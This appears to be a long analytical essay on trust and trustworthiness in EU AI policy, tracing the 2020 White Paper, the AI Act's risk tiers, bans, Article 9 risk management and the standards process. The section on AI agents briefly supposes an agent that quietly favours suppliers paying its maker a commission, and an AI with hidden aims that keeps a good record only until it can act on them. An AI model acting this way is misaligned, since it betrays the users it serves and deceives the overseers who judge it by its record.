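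Freiman proposes that scholars study how trust forms in a democracy, and above all distrust, which can reveal who has power over whom. If benefit claimants refuse to deal with an automated system, researchers who see the refusal as an obstacle to adoption will look for ways to reassure them. A researcher following Freiman would ask what the claimants know about the office, who chose the system and whether anyone consulted them. Freiman also wants scholars to become activists and to amplify the voices of groups that had no say in developing AI.

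This is a useful correction to a policy that mostly treats distrust as a problem to solve. But distrust is only a clue, because people also distrust good systems for bad reasons. Researchers would still have to examine the system and its owner, and activism could make that harder if a scholar had already decided whose distrust was justified.

### AI agents that act for their users

Much of this debate concerned systems that classify or advise. AI agents also act, for instance by sending emails or changing files. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using such an agent, points out that users have to judge both whether the agent did the task correctly and whether it should have acted at all.

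This brings AI closer to Baier's idea of trust, because a user who tells an agent to "deal with my inbox" gives it discretion that a scanner doesn't have, as a parent does with a babysitter. Ryan's argument covers only narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. An agent that can write code, book travel and answer letters is not narrow in that sense, so a critic who applies the argument to it has to show that it lacks feelings or responsibility, and cannot simply point to the narrowness of its task.

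The point about responsibility is stronger than the one about good will. *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who trust someone expect that person to answer for their conduct in the light of shared norms. An AI agent can produce a fluent justification within seconds, which looks like answering for its conduct. But it has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose, and Bryson observes that designers can easily make an artefact that ignores any penalty. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues therefore speak of reliance on AI and trust in the people behind it. They would keep "trust" as a "boundary concept", a word that several disciplines share while each keeps its own meaning. That may work in academic discussion, but it is less helpful to an inspector who has to decide whether a product passes.

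Some researchers try to substitute alignment for good will, meaning that a system pursues the aims it should. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) cites a 2024 conference paper whose title describes justified trust in AI assistants as "a function of competence and alignment". The difficult question is whom the system should be aligned with. An agent asked to find a cheaper electricity contract could compare prices perfectly and still favour suppliers that pay its maker a commission. In *Can We Build Trustworthy AI?*, Sanders and Schneier (2023) argue that people need to know whose interests an AI tool represents, and they expect such tools to spread whether or not people trust them. In the electricity case, the user's real question is whether to trust the company that made the agent, and Metzinger and Ryan said the question of trust belonged there.

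Marwala (2026), in *The "Doubt and Cross-Validate" Protocol*, advises people to trust AI enough to use it but never enough to obey it. This is sound advice for a diagnosis or a weather forecast, which the user can check before acting on it. It is harder to follow with an AI agent, which may send an email before the user has checked it.

If an AI system came to pursue aims of its own, calling it "reliable" would be as misleading as calling it "trustworthy". The expert group's 2018 draft described self-improving AI that might lose the values its designers had given it. People can judge a lift by its record because it will not behave differently once the inspector has left, but an AI system with its own aims might have a good record only because it had not yet had an opportunity to act on them.

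## From the 2020 White Paper to the AI Act: trust written into law

Ursula von der Leyen had promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of becoming Commission president. On 19 February 2020, after about 80 days, the Commission published a white paper setting out options for a law and invited public comment. It proposed the law 14 months later. By then it no longer believed that voluntary principles could win people's trust, and it wanted to make most of the expert group's seven requirements compulsory for some uses of AI.

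### The White Paper of February 2020

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes an "ecosystem of excellence", which would increase AI research, investment, skills and use, and an "ecosystem of trust", which would consist of rules. The Commission's plans for the first included a EUR 100 million pilot fund for AI and blockchain, and a programme to help public bodies buy AI systems.

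The Commission wrote that lack of trust was "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", along with a lack of investment and skills, and that clear rules would build trust and so speed up uptake. It cited no study for either claim. It had better evidence about gaps in the law, from more than 350 organisations that had tried out the expert group's voluntary checklist. Their feedback showed that existing laws covered several of the requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. This helped the Commission decide which requirements to make compulsory.

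The new duties would apply only to "high-risk" uses, which the Commission would identify with two tests. The use would have to be in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the use itself would have to be risky. A hospital's diagnostic software would probably meet both tests, while its appointment system would meet only the first. Recruitment would count as high-risk in every sector, as would remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by face recognition in a public square. Companies would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight, and pass an assessment before selling a high-risk system.

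For all other AI, the Commission suggested a voluntary label. A company that chose to meet the requirements would be bound by them and could advertise its product with a quality mark. The label was new, since the 2019 policy had offered customers nothing similar, but the Commission left it out of its proposal for the Act.

In a leaked draft of the White Paper, quoted in Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'*, the Commission had considered the stricter step of banning public and private bodies from using face recognition in public spaces for three to five years while it worked out how to assess the effects. A later draft omitted the ban, according to The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*. In the published version, the Commission promised only a broad debate on which circumstances, if any, might justify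 the technology.

### The ethicists' complaint

Two months later Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, both members of the expert group, responded in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They wrote that the Commission had "purged" the White Paper of any substantive ethical position. They also complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results or even sent the paper to its members, who had to read about it in the press.

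The complaint about ethics is only partly right. The two philosophers called compulsory assessment before sale the White Paper's strongest proposal, because it would encourage developers to think about ethics while designing a system. A rule that training data must represent women as well as men is an ethical demand, even if lawyers classify it as a matter of data quality. But the complaint holds for what the Commission left out of its list of duties. The White Paper discussed societal and environmental well-being only as an aim for research and investment, and it excluded military AI altogether.

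Metzinger and Coeckelbergh also warned that the line between high and low risk could become a "Trojan horse", letting companies bring anything without a high-risk label into Europe, where it might do harm only years later or in a field nobody had considered. They saw no good reason to single out sectors, since people often find new uses for software. The European Commission came to agree about sectors. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the Act, concluded that broad sectors were not much help in judging risk, because a court may use AI just to manage documents, while a sector that looks safe may contain a dangerous use. But the Commission kept the distinction between high and low risk.

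### Parliament's resolution of October 2020

On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted a resolution on the ethical aspects of AI, robotics and related technologies, and attached a complete draft regulation. In 2017 it had asked for a law on liability and a voluntary charter on ethics, but now it wanted ethical principles in the law itself. The draft would have required high-risk systems to meet obligations on social responsibility, gender equality and environmental sustainability as well as safety and transparency, and would have allowed companies to apply for a European certificate of ethical compliance.

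Parliament also listed the sectors and uses it considered high-risk. The European Commission accepted most of the uses, including recruiting, grading students and granting loans, but left out several others. It excluded autonomous military systems because a separate part of the EU treaties governs foreign and security policy, and election campaigns because it thought other proposed laws covered them. Parliament and the Council later put systems meant to influence elections on the Act's high-risk list.

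Parliament's researchers had estimated that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add EUR 294.9 billion to the EU's economic output and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The estimate was remarkably precise given that nobody had written the law yet, but the Commission repeated it in its own case for legislation.

### Why the Commission proposed a law

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its impact assessment listed six problems that the law should solve. Mistrust was the fifth, after dangers to safety, violations of fundamental rights, weak enforcement and legal uncertainty. The Commission treated mistrust mainly as a result of the other problems. It argued that people who repeatedly see AI endanger someone's safety or rights will be unwilling to accept it. This argument is more convincing than the one from 2018 and 2019, because a law that prevented these harms would be worth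 having even if it did not increase trust.

The Commission also explained why guidelines were not enough. It expected companies to keep adopting ethical principles to reassure customers, but wrote that such principles "cannot build the necessary trust", because the people affected cannot enforce them and no outside body has the power to check them. Consumers would also need an extraordinary amount of time to find out which promises applied to which product. Metzinger had made a similar point about voluntary ethics in 2019, when the Commission was still relying on it.

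This time the Commission cited surveys. In one survey of 9,640 companies in 30 European countries, 65% said that a lack of trust among citizens was an obstacle to adopting AI, but only 26% to 28%, depending on company size, called it a major one. The companies were also reporting their beliefs about the public, which are weaker evidence than what customers did. In the same survey, 42% of companies already used at least one AI technology and another 18% planned to, so mistrust had not stopped adoption. And 69% named a need for new laws as an obstacle, which supports the case for legal certainty at least as well as the case for trust.

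In another survey, about 56% of consumers across nine countries had low trust in the authorities' ability to control AI. This is a reason to give regulators more power, but a new law helps only if people believe the same authorities will enforce it. The Commission also admitted that it had little robust evidence of harm, because nobody was collecting the data systematically.

The Commission compared several forms of legislation, from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI, and chose binding rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. In the public consultation on the White Paper, 42.5% of respondents had supported limiting new duties to high-risk uses and 30.6% had doubts. Small companies mostly supported the limit, while more civil society organisations opposed than supported it.

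The Commission based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. It therefore had to present the Act as a market measure, not only as a law about ethics. The Act's general objective was a well-functioning single market, which it aimed to achieve by creating the right conditions for "trustworthy artificial intelligence".

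### The Act's tiers of risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) keeps the structure of the proposal, with four levels of risk. One recruitment company could own software at every level:

| Level | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk (Article 5) | Software that infers employees' emotions from their faces, with no medical or safety purpose | Nobody may sell or use it |
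| High risk (Article 6) | Software that ranks job applicants | The supplier must meet the requirements and assess the system before sale; the recruiter must use it as instructed and oversee it |
| Risk of deception (Article 50) | A chatbot that answers applicants' questions | The supplier must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No new duties; a company may join a voluntary code |

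A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs outside testing under EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its use appears on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and essential services such as credit. Legislators exempted listed uses that pose no significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task, but the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

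During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, which are separate from these levels. In 2026, they postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What became of the seven requirements

The expert group intended its 2019 requirements to apply to all AI. Legislators made most of them binding, but mainly for high-risk systems. In the table, a "provider" develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a "deployer" uses it professionally.

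| Requirement of 2019 | Main articles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (human oversight) | Duty for high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management); 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Duty for high-risk systems |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 (data) | Duty on data quality for high-risk systems; privacy mostly left to the GDPR |
| Transparency | 11 (documentation); 12 (automatic logs); 13 (instructions for deployers); 50 (chatbots, deepfakes and similar) | Duty, but narrower: most of the information goes to deployers and authorities |
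| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (checks for bias); 27 (effects on fundamental rights); 95 (codes of conduct) | Narrowed: checks for bias are a duty, inclusive design is voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 (codes of conduct) | Voluntary |
| Accountability | 17 (quality management); also 11, 12 and 27 | Duty for high-risk systems, mostly as internal procedures and records |

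The change from ethics to law made some requirements much more specific. The expert group's checklist included a question about who was responsible for oversight, and a hospital could give any honest answer. Under the Act, the provider of software that ranks emergency patients has to design it so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The hospital has to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But the Act does not specify how much time a nurse should have for each patient, so a hospital could still appoint a well-trained nurse who has no time to question the software's rankings.

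Legislators also weakened some duties during the negotiations. The Commission had proposed that training data be "free of errors and complete", which Smuha and Morandini, in *Trustworthy AI through regulation?*, called practically unachievable. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible". The change is sensible, because inspectors can't use a rule nobody can meet to tell careful companies from careless ones, but it will also make violations harder to prove.

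Smuha and Morandini also objected that the proposal imposed duties on companies but gave hardly any rights to the people AI affects. A rejected applicant, for example, could not complain to a regulator. Parliament and the Council partly corrected this. Anyone can now complain to the authorities about a breach, and people can ask deployers to explain certain decisions they make with the help of a high-risk system.

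Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The duty is narrow, covering only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys a hiring tool does not have to do the assessment, although the tool can determine who gets a job.

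Well-being lost the most in the move into law. Under Article 95, the authorities encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which may include measures to save energy, design systems inclusively and protect vulnerable people. Providers of high-risk systems must report incidents that seriously harm the environment, and makers of general-purpose models must document energy use, but these are small exceptions. A provider can still meet every requirement for a high-risk system without reducing energy use or considering the system's effect on society as a whole.

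In its negotiating position of June 2023, Parliament proposed an article requiring everyone subject to the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, including social and environmental well-being. Negotiators dropped the article. Instead, the seven requirements appear in recital 27, where legislators call them "non-binding ethical principles". In *Building on the EU's unique strategy for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Costa (2024) quotes the recital's call for developers to apply the principles "when possible" and warns that ethics may lose its force if it stays mainly in non-binding texts.

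The method of regulation partly explains the result. The Act follows EU product safety law, under which a company examines a product before selling it. A company can test whether its software works worse for women than for men, but it cannot easily test whether thousands of similar products, most of them made by other companies, will together weaken democracy or raise unemployment. Smuha and Morandini made the related criticism in 2021 that the proposal neglected harm to society beyond the rights of individuals. Legislators mention monitoring AI's long-term impacts on society and democracy in recital 27, as part of well-being, so that idea too ended up among the non-binding principles. Developers can measure energy use, however, and legislators chose not to make this a duty for high-risk systems, though they could have.

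### The return of the red lines

In 2019 Metzinger and Urs Bergmann had proposed red lines that included four subjects, and the expert group had declined to adopt them. Two returned as bans, at least in part:

| Red line proposed in the expert group | Under the Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Banned if the score leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment |
| Automatic identification by face recognition | Banned for the police in public spaces in real time, with exceptions |
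| AI that hides what it is | Allowed, but providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which excludes purely military systems |

The ban on scoring shows how legislators turned a slogan into a rule. It applies when someone rates people over time by their social behaviour or personality, and the score leads to bad treatment that is unrelated to the original data, unjustified or disproportionate. The Commission had proposed a ban for public authorities only, but the final version also covers companies.

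A city that denied people public housing because they had returned library books late would break this rule, since library records have nothing to do with housing, but a city that counted unpaid rent from an earlier public tenancy might not. Limiting the ban in this way answers the objection that an undefined ban on "scoring" would also cover school marks, but it still leaves officials and judges to decide what is proportionate.

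The leaked plan of 2020 would have temporarily banned face recognition for everyone. The AI Act's ban is permanent, but it covers only real-time identification by law enforcement. The police may still use the technology to look for particular victims or missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. They normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority.

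Smuha and Morandini wrote that each of the similar exceptions in the 2021 proposal seems reasonable, but that together they allow a government to build a mass surveillance system that later governments will find hard to remove. The objection is strong because a camera network put up to find missing children can identify demonstrators just as well. The law restricts how the police use the network, so its protection depends on whether a future government obeys or changes the law.

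Legislators required disclosure of covert AI rather than banning it, which fits what the expert group had written in its draft. The problem with a hidden chatbot is that people do not know they are talking to one, and telling them solves much of the problem.

There was no such compromise on autonomous weapons. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh pointed out in Tagesspiegel Background that Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 in 2018 for negotiations on an international ban. They suspected, without offering evidence, that the arms industry had kept the subject out of the White Paper. The EU treaties are enough to explain the omission, since they leave national security to the member states and separate defence policy from the internal market. The matter was left to governments, as some members of the expert group had wanted.

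The Commission had proposed four bans. By 2024 there were eight, including several that Parliament had pressed for, such as bans on indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet and on inferring emotions at work or school. Others concern manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, using biometric data to infer traits such as religion, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. None concerns self-improving AI or the other disputed long-term risks in the expert group's 2018 draft. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the 2026 amendment added two more bans.

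*Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them can be fined up to EUR 35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the bans, says that no safeguard, document or consent makes a prohibited practice lawful. In that sense the bans are real red lines, but the German regulator also says that authorities have to assess each case individually, because many of the definitions depend on terms such as "significant harm". Some of the weighing of interests that Metzinger wanted to exclude therefore now happens when authorities apply the definitions.

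### What the word "trustworthy" does in the law

The recitals of an EU regulation do not bind anyone by themselves, although courts use them to interpret the articles, which contain the rules. "Trust" and "trustworthy" appear mostly in the recitals:

| | Proposal, 2021 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recitals | The EU should lead in "secure, trustworthy and ethical" AI; assessments before sale should ensure "a high level of trustworthiness"; the police need to keep public trust | The same ideas, plus "the need to build trust", the uptake of trustworthy AI as the law's purpose, and a summary of the 2019 guidelines |
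| Articles | Once, in the ban on scoring the "trustworthiness" of people | Twice: in Article 1, on the law's purpose, and in Article 95, in a reference to ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI |

The Commission had been using the words "human-centric" and "trustworthy" for years, but the articles of its proposal never called AI trustworthy. Legislators later removed the word "trustworthiness" from the ban on social scoring. In June 2023, Parliament proposed adding the phrase about the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI to Article 1. The final text keeps that phrase, which is now the best-known statement of the EU's aim.

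The articles of the final 2024 AI Act mention "trustworthy" AI twice, but neither mention creates a duty. The Act defines 68 terms, and "trustworthy" is not one of them. An authority can penalise a company for missing documents or poor data, but not for making untrustworthy AI.

Article 1 can still matter in a close case, because EU courts interpret a law in the light of its purpose. Suppose a supplier claims that its hiring software only sorts applications, so it is exempt from the high-risk rules, while a rejected applicant claims that it judges people. The supplier could cite the aims of uptake and innovation, and the applicant could cite the protection of fundamental rights, which is in the same sentence. The word "trustworthy" would help neither of them much, since both would argue that their reading leads to trustworthy AI.

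In 2022 Stix wrote that policy should aim for systems that are legal and robust and work as expected. The Act's articles mostly pursue this aim, regardless of the term the recitals use for it.

To guard against too much confidence in AI, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. For the recruiters who accepted 98% of a screening tool's verdicts, this could mean a warning about the kinds of application the tool often misjudges. The article refers to "over-relying" on a system and does not mention trust.

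## Trustworthiness treated as acceptable risk: the main criticism of the Act

The AI Act never defines "trustworthy", so anyone assessing a high-risk system needs some other idea of what to look for. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that the Commission used acceptable risk as a substitute in its 2021 proposal. Their article, published online in February 2023 and in print in 2024, analyses the proposal, but most of the argument also applies to the final law.

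### The argument

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt reconstruct the Commission's reasoning roughly as follows:

1. AI with unacceptable risks is banned, and a high-risk system may go on sale only if its remaining risks are acceptable.
2. A system that passes this test is trustworthy.
3. Technical experts, mostly the developer's own, decide what is acceptable.
4. Citizens will trust the systems that pass, and use them.

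Laux and colleagues found no mention of acceptable risk in the 2020 White Paper. They trace the idea to the expert group's guidelines, in which the group calls for preventing "unacceptable harm" and asks developers whether a system makes an "unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions".

They write that the Commission "explicitly" chose this meaning of trustworthiness, which is too strong. The Commission never wrote that trustworthy means acceptably risky, and high-risk systems also have to meet requirements on data, records and human oversight. But this reading is a fair inference, because someone has to decide how much effort each requirement deserves, and that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

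The main objection is to the third step. Engineers can measure how often a system fails, but their expertise does not settle how often it should be allowed to fail or who should bear the harm. Laux and colleagues call the Commission's approach paternalistic and contrast it with a participatory one, in which laypeople help assess risks and decide on rules. In the working paper that preceded the article, Laux and colleagues (2022) more bluntly called the proposal "technocratic risk-regulation".

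The fourth step is also doubtful. Surveys show that people who trust the institutions managing a risk tend to find the risk acceptable, but researchers disagree about which causes which. If trust in institutions leads to acceptance, people have to trust the Act and its enforcers before they will accept AI. If acceptance leads to trust, then trust depends on how risky AI seems to citizens, who may judge the risk very differently from a developer's engineers. In either case, a developer's judgement does not produce trust by itself.

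### What the research on public services found

To find out what produces trust, Laux and colleagues reviewed research on AI in the public sector, where people often cannot choose another provider. In April 2022 they searched two databases and found 541 different papers. They kept 71 after screening, of which 38 mainly argued about what ought to happen and 33 were empirical.

They then sorted the papers by who trusts, whom or what they trust, and whether trust is the cause or the result. They kept papers in which trust is the result and citizens trust either a public institution or, because of laws and other institutions, its AI. Only 22 papers, 13 normative and 9 empirical, met all three conditions.

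The normative papers mostly favoured public accountability, including explanations of decisions, ways to challenge them, and independent tribunals. Their authors also saw the difficulty that most citizens cannot check a technical explanation for themselves. The empirical results were mixed:

| What researchers studied | What they found |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of world events and of reoffending | People gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human's, even an expert's |
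| Human and algorithmic judges, with US residents | People trusted the human judges more and were less willing to take a case to an algorithmic one |
| Government chatbots in Japan | People trusted them less on parenting than on tax or sorting waste |
| Care plans made with AI in Japan | More people preferred the AI-assisted plan when told that a human was still involved in the decision |
| A Chinese tax office's voice robot | Using it had no significant relationship with trust in government |

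These results give little support to a single law meant to raise trust in every kind of AI. AI that sorts waste and AI that advises parents would both fall outside the proposal's high-risk list, but people in the Japanese study reacted to them differently.

Laux and colleagues stress that none of the empirical studies had EU citizens as participants. This may be slightly overstated, because one of the nine studies reports British government research from 2016, when Britain was still in the EU. Laux and colleagues also acknowledge that their search was narrow. But the academic research they found contained almost no evidence for the Commission's claim, which was about Europeans.

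They conclude that people may trust systems that are untrustworthy and distrust systems that are trustworthy. As evidence, they cite people's reluctance to use algorithmic courts, and research in which discrimination by an algorithm caused less outrage than discrimination by a person. The finding about human involvement is the most useful to a dishonest provider, because if people trust a system more when a human is involved, the provider can gain their trust by adding a human who has no effect on the system's decisions.

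### A hiring tool under Article 9

The rule on acceptable risk is in Article 9, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management system. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, the provider must look for and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse.

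Suppose a company sells software that tells employers which applicants to invite and which to reject. It might go through Article 9 like this:

| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Identify risks | It suspects that the tool rejects good applicants who have taken a career break, most of whom are women, and that recruiters will accept its verdicts without reading the applications |
| Estimate them | It tests the tool on 1,000 qualified people with a break and 1,000 without; the tool wrongly rejects 150 of the first group and 60 of the second |
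| Change the design | It retrains the tool without employment dates, and the figures become 80 and 60 |
| Add controls | The tool shows recruiters a warning before they reject someone with a break |
| Inform and train | The instructions describe the remaining gap, and the company offers recruiters a course |
| Judge the residual risk | It decides whether 80 wrong rejections against 60 is acceptable |

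Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the company does, because it runs the risk management system and, for a hiring tool, also carries out the assessment before sale. An authority can later inspect the company's work and disagree.

The company can choose between two benchmarks. If recruiters working by hand used to reject 120 of the 1,000 qualified people with a break, the tool is a clear improvement. But these people are still a third more likely to be wrongly rejected than applicants who never took a break. Both comparisons are accurate, and further testing will not show which one should be used, but a company that wants to sell the tool has an obvious reason to prefer the first.

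Suppose one of the 80 applies for a job and is rejected. The employer has to tell her that it uses the system. If the rejection significantly affects her, she can ask the employer to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. She might learn that the system gave her a low score for recent experience, but she would not learn that it wrongly rejects people like her more often than others, because Article 9 gives her no right to see the test results or the company's reasons for accepting them.

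She can complain to the authority, but a wrong rejection does not in itself breach Article 9 if it falls within a risk the company properly assessed and accepted. She could also sue under discrimination law, where the figures of 80 and 60 might help her if she could get them.

The Commission's proposal required providers to communicate residual risks to the "user", meaning whoever used the system in their work, such as an employer. Laux and colleagues observed that the proposal defined no role for the people an AI system makes decisions or predictions about. The rights that legislators added later apply only after someone else has decided which risks those people should bear.

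### How far must a provider reduce the risk?

The Commission proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that this was unworkable because a developer can always take one more precaution.

They draw on the history of medical devices. The Commission had copied the phrase "as far as possible" from EU rules on such devices but left out the rules' definition, under which nobody has to reduce a risk so far that the balance between the device's benefits and risks gets worse. In 2010 the Commission had also objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider costs. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

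The organisations that certify medical devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. This is good evidence that a rule against considering costs can lead manufacturers to hide the calculation, though it comes from an industry with an interest in a looser rule.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of what is reasonable. Courts in negligence cases weigh how likely and severe the harm is against how burdensome a precaution would be and how much it would reduce the activity's usefulness. Low speed limits save lives but make driving less useful, which is why drivers may go faster than five kilometres an hour. They also suggested a stricter version, "as low as reasonably practicable", which excuses a company from a precaution only if the burden is grossly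 disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose the company behind the hiring tool could cut wrong rejections from 80 to 76 per 1,000 by buying better training data for EUR 400,000. If the tool screens 50,000 qualified people with career breaks each year, the better data would spare 200 of them a wrong rejection in the first year, at a cost of EUR 2,000 per person.

| Test | Does the company have to buy the data? |
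|---|---|
| As far as possible, ignoring cost | Yes |
| As far as is reasonable | It may refuse if the cost outweighs the benefit |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Yes, unless EUR 2,000 is grossly disproportionate to the harm of a wrong rejection |

Under a reasonableness test, the company must state its trade-off, but it still decides how much weight to give someone else's lost job. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this objection seriously because a commercial provider will tend to resolve doubts in favour of lower costs. They therefore want uncertainty to count in favour of precaution, and they want regulators and affected groups to take part in the judgement.

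The final text is a compromise. Legislators replaced "as far as possible" with Parliament's wording, "as far as technically feasible". They also followed the Council in covering only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. But they left out Parliament's proposals that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable and that providers involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant.

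The result leaves open whether the company must buy the training data. On a strict reading it must, because buying the data is technically feasible. But Article 9 also calls for measures that are "appropriate and targeted" and strike "an appropriate balance", so a lenient reading would let the company consider the price. Legal scholars have argued for both kinds of reading. The omission of Parliament's proposal on stakeholders was probably the greater loss, because the proposal would have brought someone other than the provider into the decision.

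### The standards

Companies will look for the answer in technical standards. A slide presentation by the Council of the EU, *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025), explains that an organisation that follows a harmonised standard may presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. In a summary of the 2023 article, Fraser (2023) compares standards and the "state of the art" to a "pressure valve", because a company that meets them can say it has done enough.

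The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and they gave the task to a joint committee, JTC 21. The trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop two of the main standards, on risk management and on trustworthiness, jointly with the international standards bodies, citing the special European context.

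Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared that standards bodies would decide how much risk to people's rights was acceptable, without the expertise or political legitimacy to do so. The committee has so far left that decision to providers. Its draft risk standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". According to its introduction, the provider evaluates whether the residual risks are acceptable.

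Legislators have thus passed the question to the standards committee, which has passed it back to the company. This process has some value, because a company following the draft needs a policy for setting its criteria and keeps a risk management file that an inspector could read. An annex also covers setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is only informative, so companies do not have to follow it. The company behind the hiring tool could still choose either benchmark.

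The second standard that ETUC mentioned is titled "AI trustworthiness framework". Its project page at DIN, the German standards institute, describes a framework of terms, concepts and general requirements for the trustworthiness of AI systems. The committee has divided the standard into parts and apparently rearranged them during the work, since DIN lists the second part as accuracy and robustness, while a later Luxembourg list names transparency.

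The first part is about logging. CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* requires a system to record events automatically, so that an authority or the provider can later reconstruct how it was working. For the hiring tool, the logs might show whether the version that rejected an applicant was the one the company had tested. This meaning of trustworthiness is modest but useful because it gives inspectors something to check, though it has almost nothing to do with whether applicants trust the tool.

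By late 2026, only one standard in this table could give a company a presumption of compliance with the Act. The status of the drafts comes from CEN's page and a July data sheet by Luxembourg's standards body (Portail Qualité, *AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026). The date of the Official Journal notice comes from *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

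| Standard | Status |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Published in 2026; the Commission announced its listing in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October |
| Risk management | Draft of May 2026, sent out for comment |
| Trustworthiness framework, logging | Draft sent out for comment on 28 May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| Trustworthiness framework, transparency and human oversight | In development in July 2026 |

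A company could therefore show that it had proper procedures before it had an official standard for judging risk.

The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Britain, Serbia and Türkiye. Fraser and Bello y Villarino write that people from the technology industry typically fill such bodies. Civil society groups often lack the money to take part or do not meet the conditions for membership. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to involve small companies, civil society and experts on fundamental rights.

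Outsiders still find it hard to follow how EU standards for AI are developed. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Replies to the criticism

A defender of the Act can answer that a law should aim at trustworthiness and leave trust to citizens. Laux and colleagues accept much of this, agreeing that a state can enforce trustworthiness with audits and penalties but cannot command trust. The defence also fits Onora O'Neill's aim of well-placed trust. On this view, the missing evidence about European citizens is a problem only for the Commission's promise of greater uptake.

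Laux and colleagues accuse the Commission of trying to engineer trust. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), an essay whose subtitle asks why the Act risks "displaced trust", makes almost the opposite complaint. It points out that the Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting any explicit goal for human trust, whether in other people or in institutions, and asks whether human trust plays a role in the law at all.

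The two criticisms apply to different parts of the law, because legislators mentioned the need to build trust in the recitals but not in the binding articles. A job applicant mainly wants to know whether the employer will treat her fairly, and she cannot learn that from the fact that a hiring tool passed its assessment. This does not mean legislators should have set a target for trust, since companies could have met it through advertising.

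The second reply is that all product safety law accepts some risk. CEN's draft on logging quotes the general EU definition of a product presenting a risk as one whose possible harm goes beyond what is "considered reasonable and acceptable". Ladders, for example, are sold without a public consultation. A zero-risk standard would also rule out human recruiters, because they too make mistakes and discriminate.

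This reply shows that acceptable risk is unavoidable, but a hiring tool differs from a ladder in two ways. The person who buys a ladder usually both benefits from it and bears the risk, whereas the employer benefits from a hiring tool and applicants bear the risk. People also notice when they fall off a ladder, but a qualified person whom the tool rejects will usually assume that someone better got the job. If a manufacturer sets the level of acceptable risk too high, there may therefore be no record of accidents to show it.

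Laux and colleagues also object that the Act draws a sharp line between trustworthy and untrustworthy systems before sale, whereas trustworthiness has to be maintained over time. This objection is weaker because Article 9 requires a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, and the provider has to evaluate risks that appear after sale. The weakness of this requirement is that the provider does most of the re-evaluation itself.

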